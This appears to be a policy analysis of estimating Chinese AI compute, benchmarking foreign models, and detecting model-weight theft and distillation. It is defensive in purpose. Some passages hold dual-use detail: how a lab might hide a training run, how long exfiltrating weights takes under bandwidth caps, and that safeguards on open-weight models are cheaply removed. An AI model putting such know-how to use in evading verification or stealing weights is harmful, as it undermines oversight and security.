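All three measure what the buildings could support, but some of the racks are empty, so Epoch multiplies the capacity by 76 percent, the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding district. Without this step, the figure would be about a third higher. The rate is a weak point in the estimate because Huawei may fill its racks faster or slower than its neighbours.

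### From megawatts to training compute

An analyst estimates the number of accelerators at a site by dividing the site's power by the power each accelerator needs, including its share of everything else on the site. An Nvidia H100 alone draws about 0.7 kilowatts. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 150 MW with servers and networking, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At a similar allowance of 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, a 100 MW site holds about 71,000.

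The compute of a training run is then

accelerators × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves. If a site runs about 71,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the total is about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). The run would use about 55 times the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model.

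The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, where the analyst has also missed some of the sites.

| Situation | Accelerators | Compute in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 71,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| The chips do 40 percent as much work per watt | 71,000 | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Half the power goes to other kinds of computing | 36,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| The run uses 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chips' speed | 71,000 | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
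| Five linked 20 MW sites share the run, and slow links cut utilisation to 30 percent | 71,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| The analyst finds only two of those five sites and assumes 40 percent utilisation | 29,000 | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |

The 40 percent efficiency figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which Xataka cites as saying that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as the Chinese ones. Epoch estimates that Huawei has installed about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs at Horinger, equivalent in total computing power to 81,000 H100s. The site therefore needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100 equivalent. An analyst who assumed the site used American chips would overestimate what Huawei could train there.

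Cooling can also help show how much of a site is for AI, because accelerators run hotter than ordinary servers. Epoch leaves one of Horinger's three zones out of its AI estimate because that zone has too little cooling. This method works less well when accelerators and ordinary servers share a building.

Split training runs can make an analyst's estimate too low or too high. In the last row of the table, the analyst credits the lab with about half of the true total. An analyst could also overestimate by adding up buildings that are never used for the same run. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometres apart with a common owner or operator as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them.

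Even if analysts identify the chips correctly and find every site, the original answer widens to between 1.2 and 3.9 × 10²⁶ if the power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 and utilisation is anywhere from 30 to 50 percent. Analysts also have to guess the length of the run. The calculation gives the most computing a lab could probably do at the site in 90 days, and the result would be the same if the lab spent all 90 days serving customers.

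### Comparing sites with shipments

Suppose trade records show that a country has received 100,000 accelerators, but analysts have found sites there with only 50 megawatts of power for them. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those sites can run about 36,000 accelerators, so about 64,000 are unaccounted for. Analysts would have to rule out several innocent explanations before concluding that somebody had smuggled them to China.

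Some of the accelerators may still be in boxes, like the equipment at Megaspeed's data centre. The buyer may have stocked up before an expected ban or may be waiting for a grid connection. Epoch usually assumes three months between sale and installation. If the 100,000 accelerators arrived evenly over a year, that delay would explain 25,000 of the missing ones.

The records may also miscount accelerators. Nvidia's GB200 contains two B200 processors, so 50,000 GB200s could be counted as 100,000 accelerators in one database and 50,000 in another. The power estimate could also be too low. If the known sites support 70 MW, they can run 50,000 accelerators and the gap falls to 50,000.

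The most likely explanation is that the analysts haven't found all the sites. If they had found 46 percent of the country's capacity, the same share that Epoch has found worldwide, the real total would be about 109 MW, enough for 78,000 accelerators. Only 22,000 would be unaccounted for. If they had found 79 percent, the top of Epoch's range, the gap would be 55,000. At 30 percent, the bottom of the range, the country would have room for more accelerators than it had received. An analyst therefore needs a good estimate of how many sites haven't been found before saying anything about diversion.

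A second comparison six months later would help distinguish diverted accelerators from those waiting for a building. Only those waiting should gradually disappear from the gap as new sites open, although new deliveries could obscure the change. Inspectors could then ask the buyers with the largest remaining gaps for serial numbers.

Checking Epoch's chip estimates against sales data can also be partly circular. When Epoch has no direct evidence of which chips a site uses, it infers the type from what the owner has bought.

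National totals have similar problems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips rented abroad, and estimated a total equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s. In a companion ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino, who had not seen that result, estimated how much computing Chinese companies need and got almost the same number.

The agreement between the two estimates means less than it seems to, because Corvino's depends heavily on an assumption. He calculated that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20 percent of the country's chips are working at any moment, because others are in reserve, in transit or between jobs. He considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. At 30 percent the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10 percent it would be 5.6 million. Both writers say their estimates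 could be far off.

### Could a lab hide a frontier training run?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the outward signs of a data centre disappear as it shrinks, which makes small sites easy to hide. A site with the capacity of 10,000 H100s needs roughly 10 MW, using the paper's slightly lower allowance of one kilowatt per chip. It also needs large cooling equipment on a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres, which is an unusual combination. At a tenth of the size, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s would fit in a shipping container.

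The evidence for a detection limit near 10 MW is thin. It comes mainly from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. In its test, the program found every site above 10 MW and missed the four sites below that. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they depend on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also think a government that actively tried could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

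A hidden 10 MW site would be too small for a frontier training run. If both sites used 1.4 kilowatts a chip, it would need two and a half years to match what a 100 MW site does in 90 days. It would also be much smaller than the largest known sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million H100s. Since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, so a developer trying to keep up in secret would have to hide more power use each year.

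In his CSIS paper, Harithas suggests that China might disguise large clusters by putting them at aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near hydroelectric dams, where their electricity use would look normal. Smelters, like data centres, draw a lot of power day and night. But the site would still need cooling, and an analyst could check whether the smelter was producing as much aluminium as its electricity use implied.

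Teague and colleagues consider a disguised industrial building the easiest site to conceal, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention. Building unnoticed in a mine or other underground space is harder, though a government could present the digging as ordinary mining. Scher and Thiergart point out that agencies already have ways to detect underground construction. An underground data centre also has to get rid of as much heat as one on the surface.

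Underwater sites look like a poor choice. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures increase in proportion to chip count, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Many repairs require somebody to unplug and clean a connector, which is very hard in a sealed capsule on the seabed. The builder would also need one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay the right power cables, and analysts can track those ships.

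Splitting a training run among smaller sites makes each one harder to spot, but there are more of them to find. If a service had an independent 30 percent chance of finding each of ten sites, it would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding one might not help much, since it would probably look like an ordinary small data centre. The service would need a human source or intercepted messages to learn that the site was part of a larger run. Harithas says China is reportedly already training models across several data centres, although he thinks doing this well would require technical breakthroughs.

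Counting chips can't rule out a hidden site either. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips are untraced, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, at ten times the size of the clusters they think a government might be able to conceal. In China, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 4 percent of ChinaTalk's total for the country, far smaller than the uncertainty in that total.

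The best time to look for a site is probably during construction. Horinger's buildings took an average of about two years from the start of the outer shell to full operation, and during that time workers, equipment suppliers and local officials learned something about the project. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues recommend collecting suppliers' records because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. They also propose inspections for hidden clusters and checks of building plans for secret rooms. Both would require China's agreement, but an intelligence service can start with the suppliers, especially any in allied countries.

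A lab may find it easier to hide a data centre's use than its location. It could build a large data centre openly, say it is for serving customers, and train a model there at night or for a few months. There is no evidence that DeepSeek intends to do this in Inner Mongolia, but satellite images would not show whether it was.

Koopmanschap and Barten also expect better training methods to reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. A hidden 10 MW site may never produce the world's best model, but each year it could train a model closer to those that only the largest sites could produce a few years before.

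## Measuring what foreign models can do

A training site's power supply limits how much computing can go into a model, but it doesn't show how well the model performs. Officials want to know how good a foreign lab's released and unreleased models are, and whether the lab is catching up with its American competitors. Released models are by far the easiest to assess, because anyone with enough computers can test them.

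The main tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It mostly uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers.

### Testing a released model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in detail. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, so anyone could download its weights.

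CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers instead of sending questions to Z.ai. A tester who uses the developer's servers may reveal the questions to the developer, and can't be sure which version of the model is answering. But a mistake in an independent set-up could make the model look worse than it is, so CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results before trusting the results of its own tests.

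The next step is to give every model the same tools and the same allowance of work, because most models do better when they can work for longer. CAISI measures work in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Each token a model writes counts in full, each distinct token it reads counts as 23 percent of a token, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds another 2 percent of a token. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads 500,000 distinct ones or, counting repeats, 10 million in total. It has used 300,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 615,000 weighted tokens. That exceeds the limit of 500,000 on one of CAISI's software tests but is within the limit of a million on another.

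Giving every model the same token limit makes the comparison fair, but it can underrate a model that needs many tokens to do its best. A foreign military with its own servers might be willing to use that many. An official worried about the worst case should ask for a second run with a much higher limit.

Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended, so a tester who left it out could have ranked the model well behind American ones that it nearly matched. Refusals can also hide ability. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without the outer safeguards that block dangerous requests. It left in place the refusals that developers had trained into each model, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them.

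To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI borrows item response theory from educational testing. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro that spring, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

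A single score hides a model's particular strengths because the formula assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. A lab whose model is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking gets a middling score that accurately describes neither ability.

Finally, the testers report cost and margins of error. V4 was priced higher than GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, for reading new text and lower for writing it. Prices per token are a poor guide to cost, because some models use more tokens than others, so CAISI compared what the two models cost on tasks that both had solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Their abilities were also hard to tell apart, because V4's score had a margin of error of 28 points and GPT-5.4 mini's score of 749 had a margin of 46.

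### CAISI's results so far

CAISI's first evaluation of a Chinese developer's models came in September 2025, and several have followed.

| Model and developer | CAISI's report | Main finding | One of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.1 and R1, DeepSeek | September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption | V3.1 solved 40% of the hacking tasks in Cybench; GPT-5 solved 73.5% |
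| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at release, but only modestly better than V3.1 | Also 40% on Cybench |
| V4 Pro, DeepSeek | May 2026 | About 8 months behind | 44% on PortBench, a private software test; GPT-5.5 scored 78% |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | 42% on PortBench |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot (hacking only) | July 2026 | Well below the best American models | 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks |

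The headline of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation was about shortcomings and risks, but the later reports are more mixed. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking slightly outscored GPT-5 on one set of maths problems but solved far fewer hacking tasks. It also measured censorship, and found that Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

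The sharpest disagreement between a developer and its testers was over V4. DeepSeek's published scores put the model roughly level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on public science and maths questions, but it scored 14 to 17 percentage points lower on hacking challenges, abstract puzzles and PortBench, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language.

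CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, which is a good answer to the suspicion that the American agency picked tests that Chinese models fail. Because PortBench is private, developers can't train on it, but outsiders also can't check whether it is a good test.

These evaluations also show that scores can date a model's abilities only roughly. CAISI matched V4 with GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, from December. Yet CAISI ran eight of the same tests on V4 and GLM-5.2, and on seven of them the differences were small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 did noticeably better only on hacking challenges, where CAISI had estimated V4's score from a partial run. The July tests also left out the abstract puzzles that V4 had done badly on. CAISI's overall scores also draw on some older benchmarks, so GLM-5.2 may have been somewhat better, but the change of tests could account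 for part of the four-month gap.

Kimi K3 was harder to test. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

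ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one should be harder to attack.

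Kimi K3's overall hacking score is less certain than those of other models because it is based on ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench results also seem to vary with the set-up, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later.

### Turning points into months

Officials usually hear about the gap in months, which are easier to understand than points on an index. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, on which the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. At that rate, a model that is 5 points behind is about 4 months behind.

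How many months a 5-point gap represents depends on how fast the leading models are improving. It would be six months if they gained 10 points a year, but three months if they gained 20. The gap in months can therefore shrink because American models are improving faster, even if the difference in ability stays the same. An official who hears that the gap has fallen from six months to three might wrongly conclude that foreign models are catching up.

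Another way to measure the gap is to look up when American models reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

Dividing the gap in points by the average pace of improvement gives a less stable estimate. When Kimi K2.6 appeared, it trailed GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, by 6.1 points, or 4.9 months. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap grew to 7.8 points, or 6.2 months, although Kimi K2.6 hadn't changed.

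For open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points. At the average rate of 15 points a year, an 8-point gap would be a lag of 6.4 months. Because the two figures can't be converted into each other at that rate, anyone quoting one should say whether it is the lag or the gap.

The scores are also quite uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equivalent to almost nine months of progress. Some errors probably affect all models alike, which would make the gap between two models more certain than either score. Even so, a difference of a month or two between published estimates means very little.

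### The estimates compared

| Estimate | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | The best Chinese and American models, on a general index |
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, on tests in five fields |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average since January | Open-weight models and the best closed ones, on the general index |
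| CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 for hacking | GLM-5.2 and the American models it resembled |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and the best closed models, on hacking only |

In April 2026, Mahmood (2026) also told a House committee, in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, that China was "generally considered" to be seven months behind. His footnote cites Epoch AI's January estimate, so the testimony is not independent confirmation. At the same hearing, Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, said only "several months or more", which is vaguer but fits all the estimates in the table.

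Epoch's averages of four and seven months cover different periods and different models. The leading open-weight models on its index in early 2026 were all Chinese, so by then the two comparisons involved much the same labs. The shorter lag may mean that Chinese labs had narrowed the gap since 2023. But CAISI reported a lag of eight months at about the same time as Epoch reported four, probably partly because CAISI used private tests.

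UK AISI's range is wide because GLM-5.2 did better on some kinds of hacking than others. It performed like Opus 4.6, which was about four months old, on narrow tasks and like Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks. The institute had earlier found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This is fairly good evidence that the gap in hacking narrowed, since the same testers measured it both times.

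The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further, arguing in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the CCP that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as hacking. It notes that NIST identified a Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, and that an unnamed American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If that comparison is right, the gap was about five months, close to the figure the committee rejects. The committee's better argument is that even a six-month lead may be too short to be safe, because the Zhipu model's weights are public and anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

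Percentage gaps are even less useful to officials. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October 2026 that Chinese models trailed by 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, with a score of 81.1 against 83.4, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. By late November, the best Chinese model on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, had 47 points against the leader's 65, a gap of 28 percent. Different models led by then, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests. But percentage gaps also shrink whenever scores approach the top of a scale, even if the best model is still much better at hard tasks.

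A Chinese model's ranking can change because of developments outside China. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models.

The latest figures suggest that the gap is growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also says the gap could reach nine months, but doesn't show how that figure was calculated. Six months is a reasonable working estimate of the gap in general ability, but officials shouldn't make decisions that depend on whether the true gap is four months or eight.

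### How the models got their scores

A benchmark score doesn't show how a model acquired an ability. A model distilled from a better one may solve the same problems as a model developed independently. Officials need to know which happened, because a lab that depends on copying will probably progress more slowly if American companies block the copying.

Mahmood argues that the steady gap is evidence of copying, because distillation would naturally keep Chinese models a few months behind year after year, while independent research would be very unlikely to. But Epoch's estimates of the gap range from 4 to 14 months, so it wasn't very steady. Chinese labs could also stay a few months behind by reading American papers, hiring from the same universities and waiting for computing to get cheaper. Chan accepts that the distillation campaigns are serious, but says they can't fully explain the progress,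 because American researchers recognise real innovations in the papers that Chinese labs publish.

Events in autumn 2026 gave limited evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. After American companies strengthened their defences against it, Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites one anonymous source who partly blamed those defences. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

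The American rule on overseas data centres took effect in the same month, which makes it harder to tell what caused these delays. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan suggested a way to separate the two causes. Blocking distillation should mainly hurt the updates between big releases, because developers use other models' answers to refine a model they have already built. The next flagship needs a very large training run, so losing rented computers should mainly hurt that. If Moonshot's minor updates kept improving while its next flagship was delayed, a shortage of computing would be the likelier cause.

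Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which would raise its scores more than its usefulness. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai may have trained on the public tests, or it may just have reported the ones its model happened to do well on, as most companies would. In either case, an analyst who has only the developer's own scores should expect the model to do somewhat worse on unfamiliar work.

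### What the Chinese military asks for

Benchmarks are little help in judging whether an army can use a model. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick cite procurement documents in which units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) repeatedly asked for systems built on commercial models, especially DeepSeek's.

In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system that could translate, extract information from text, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province sought a training ground for cyber operations that could connect to DeepSeek and other large models, with functions including "intelligent attack". A further request involved propaganda and "psychological attack".

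In one request from May 2025, a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to study electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. Sixteen chips are far too few to train a frontier model, so the laboratory apparently wanted to run and adapt existing models. Both models were small, and its researchers could download them without asking DeepSeek or Alibaba.

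A lag of several months at the frontier may not matter much to an army that takes a year to buy and install a system, because it will be using old models whichever country made them. It will care more about whether the model works with its radar data and whether officers trust the answers, and no public benchmark measures either.

McFaul and Bresnick say the documents can't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. Secret units may not advertise their requests, so the published ones could overrepresent routine work such as translation. To learn whether a system performs well, an intelligence service would need to observe an exercise or obtain the unit's own test reports.

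### Models that outsiders can't test

All of the estimates in months compare models that outsiders could test, so they are inaccurate if labs on the two sides hold their models back for different lengths of time. Suppose American companies release a model three months after finishing it, Chinese companies wait only one month, and the Chinese models come out seven months after comparable American ones. The American companies finished theirs nine months before the Chinese companies did, so the seven-month estimate is too low. If a Chinese lab started to keep its best models secret, the estimate would be too high.

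DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at hacking. CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57 percent on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in CAISI's July comparison, scored 41 percent. An independent researcher limited to public models would have greatly underestimated the American lead in hacking.

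Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, in China, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. A two-week delay does little harm to testers' work, but longer restrictions would do more. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Alibaba already offers its large Qwen 4 only through its own service. CAISI could still send questions to a model like that, but Alibaba would see them, and CAISI couldn't control which version of the model answered.

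The lab's own test results would be the best evidence of what a model can do if nobody outside the lab can use it. A human source or an intercepted message might supply them. They would probably be more reliable than the published scores, since engineers need to know what isn't working, but the lab would still have chosen the tests. Without these results, analysts have to rely on indirect signs.

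Analysts can easily track staff moves, but they can also easily overrate them. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a few famous researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The size of a lab can also mislead. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, so an analyst who judged labs by headcount would have dismissed it. Hiring is more informative when several people with the same rare skill join one lab within a few months, because that suggests what the lab is trying to build.

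Orders for computing are more reliable, since a lab can't train a very large model without the chips. The orders show the scale of what the lab plans and roughly when. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent computers in Europe, and that one anonymous insider expects its next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. A delay blamed on American rules could also be an excuse for a model that isn't good enough yet. Orders are a weaker guide to how good a model will be. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times that size. If the claim holds up in independent tests, an analyst watching only for larger training runs would have missed the improvement.

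A lab may also stop publishing research on a subject. Chinese labs have described their methods in unusual detail, so a silence would stand out. The lab may have found something valuable, but it could equally be that the work failed, the team left or lawyers intervened. The silence is stronger evidence of a valuable finding if the lab keeps the same researchers and continues to publish on other subjects. Analysts would need many months to distinguish a policy of secrecy from an ordinary gap between papers.

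The earliest warning of a sudden acceleration in AI progress might be the share of a lab's research that its AI systems carry out. If a model can design and run experiments, the lab can improve its successor without hiring anyone. But only the lab can measure this share, and the result depends heavily on whether it counts lines of code written or decisions about what to try next. Executives have reason to exaggerate the figure to investors and play it down to regulators. An outside analyst might notice the acceleration only after it had begun, when the lab was releasing better models more often with the same staff and number of chips.

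## Detecting and preventing the theft of AI models

A foreign lab can also catch up by stealing from an American company. How much it gains and how likely the theft is to be noticed depend on what it steals.

"AI theft" can mean copying a model's weights, the methods used to train it, or the designs of the chips and computer systems it runs on. It can also mean a rival collecting the model's answers to distil it.

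| Loss | What the taker gains | What the taker still needs | How the company might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | The finished model, with freedom to alter it | Enough chips to run it | A large outgoing transfer; unexplained access to the files |
| Stolen training methods | A cheaper route to future models | Chips, data and skilled staff | An employee reading files unrelated to the job; a rival using an unpublished technique |
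| Stolen chip or system designs | Better hardware, or better use of existing hardware | A foundry for the chips; engineers for the systems | Unusual file copying; an employee's undisclosed second job |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities | A model of its own and chips to train it | Groups of accounts that behave alike |

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. Labs often find the same technique independently, and engineers who change jobs legally take a lot of knowledge with them. Distillation is the easiest loss to detect because every question passes through the developer's own servers.

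Stolen weights would let a rival catch up immediately, but they lose value once the developer releases a better model. Training methods stay useful for longer because engineers can apply them to the next model. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* singles out unreleased weights and training data as high-value targets, because a rival with less computing power can use them to speed up its own work.

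### Why weights are unlike other secrets

Someone who copies a model's weights has the whole product and can use it almost at once, whereas the Soviet engineers who copied Intel's chip still needed a factory that could make it. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and could fit in the memory of thirteen Nvidia H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. The sixteen H100s that a Chinese military laboratory asked for in 2025 would hold such a model and leave some memory free for running it.

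The developer still has its own copy after the theft, so nothing is missing. The thief can run the model in a building with no internet connection, where the developer cannot block an account or read usage logs. The thief can also train away the model's refusals, as anyone can with a published model.

This matters most for models that developers have held back. At a House subcommittee hearing on 4 June, the chairman, Andy Ogles, said the most advanced hacking model had been judged too dangerous for public release and shared with about 50 large companies instead (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). That month Anthropic said it was giving about 150 more organisations access to its Mythos model (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). Customers with this kind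 of access can normally query a model but don't hold its weights. Each new customer is another possible route for distillation, but anyone who stole the weights could bypass the access restrictions entirely.

The main difficulty in stealing a model is its size. Sending one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second and about 9 days at 10 megabits a second, so developers try to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

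A tight limit on outgoing data is practical because a model's answers are small. If a token is about four bytes of text, a service that writes a million tokens a second needs to send only 32 megabits a second. If its engineers capped outgoing data at 35 megabits a second, a thief using all the spare capacity would need about a month to extract the weights, which would give the company time to notice traffic that doesn't match any customer's request.

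The limit does not stop an employee from leaving with a storage drive, and it does not cover the legitimate copies that a developer sends to its other data centres and cloud suppliers. It also gives almost no protection to written secrets, since 2,000 pages of plain text come to roughly 6 megabytes, which would take about five seconds to send at 10 megabits a second.

### How secure the developers are

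The usual scale for model security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. Each of the scale's five levels is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A skilled professional working alone | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | $1 million |
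| 4 | A leading state service on a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state service on a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

RAND thought level 5 was out of reach at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies. A frontier model might well justify a top-priority operation, given the Ministry of State Security's reported campaign to obtain AI chips.

Outsiders cannot easily place a developer on this scale. Anthropic and OpenAI grade themselves under their own policies, and a company that published its defences in detail would help thieves. When Anthropic tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it said the new standard was meant to stop most attackers, but not the most sophisticated state hackers or insiders. That would put its target at around level 3. The same year, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage,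 Report Says* described an outside report in which insiders warned that AI labs were struggling with basic security.

Both accounts are more than a year old, and the labs have had strong reasons to improve their security since. But in 2026 officials evidently still doubted that companies could protect their models alone. President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, provides for security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone", and Feith told the House Intelligence Committee that no private company could match the hackers and intelligence of a hostile state.

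### The Ding case

The best-documented American case involves the theft of system designs. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei (Leon) Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The House Select Committee on the CCP calls it the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

According to the committee, he took more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputing infrastructure while secretly serving as chief technology officer of an AI startup in China. Feith puts the total at more than 2,000 pages. Files like these could help a startup build and run a large computing cluster, but the startup would still have to buy the chips and train a model.

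The case also shows why a company may struggle to catch an insider. Engineers have good reasons to open technical files, and a few thousand pages are hard to notice in a large company's network traffic. An undeclared job in China is a much clearer warning, but an employer's records won't usually show it. Feith thinks the important question is what the government and the industry changed after Ding was caught.

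One conviction is of very little use for estimating how much theft there is. Prosecutors need a named suspect and files they can describe in open court, so a successful intrusion by a foreign state would be much less likely to end in a trial.

### Distillation in numbers

More is publicly known about distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running "industrial-scale campaigns" against its models, with more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Checking each account separately would miss most of the campaign, so a company has to look for accounts that act together.

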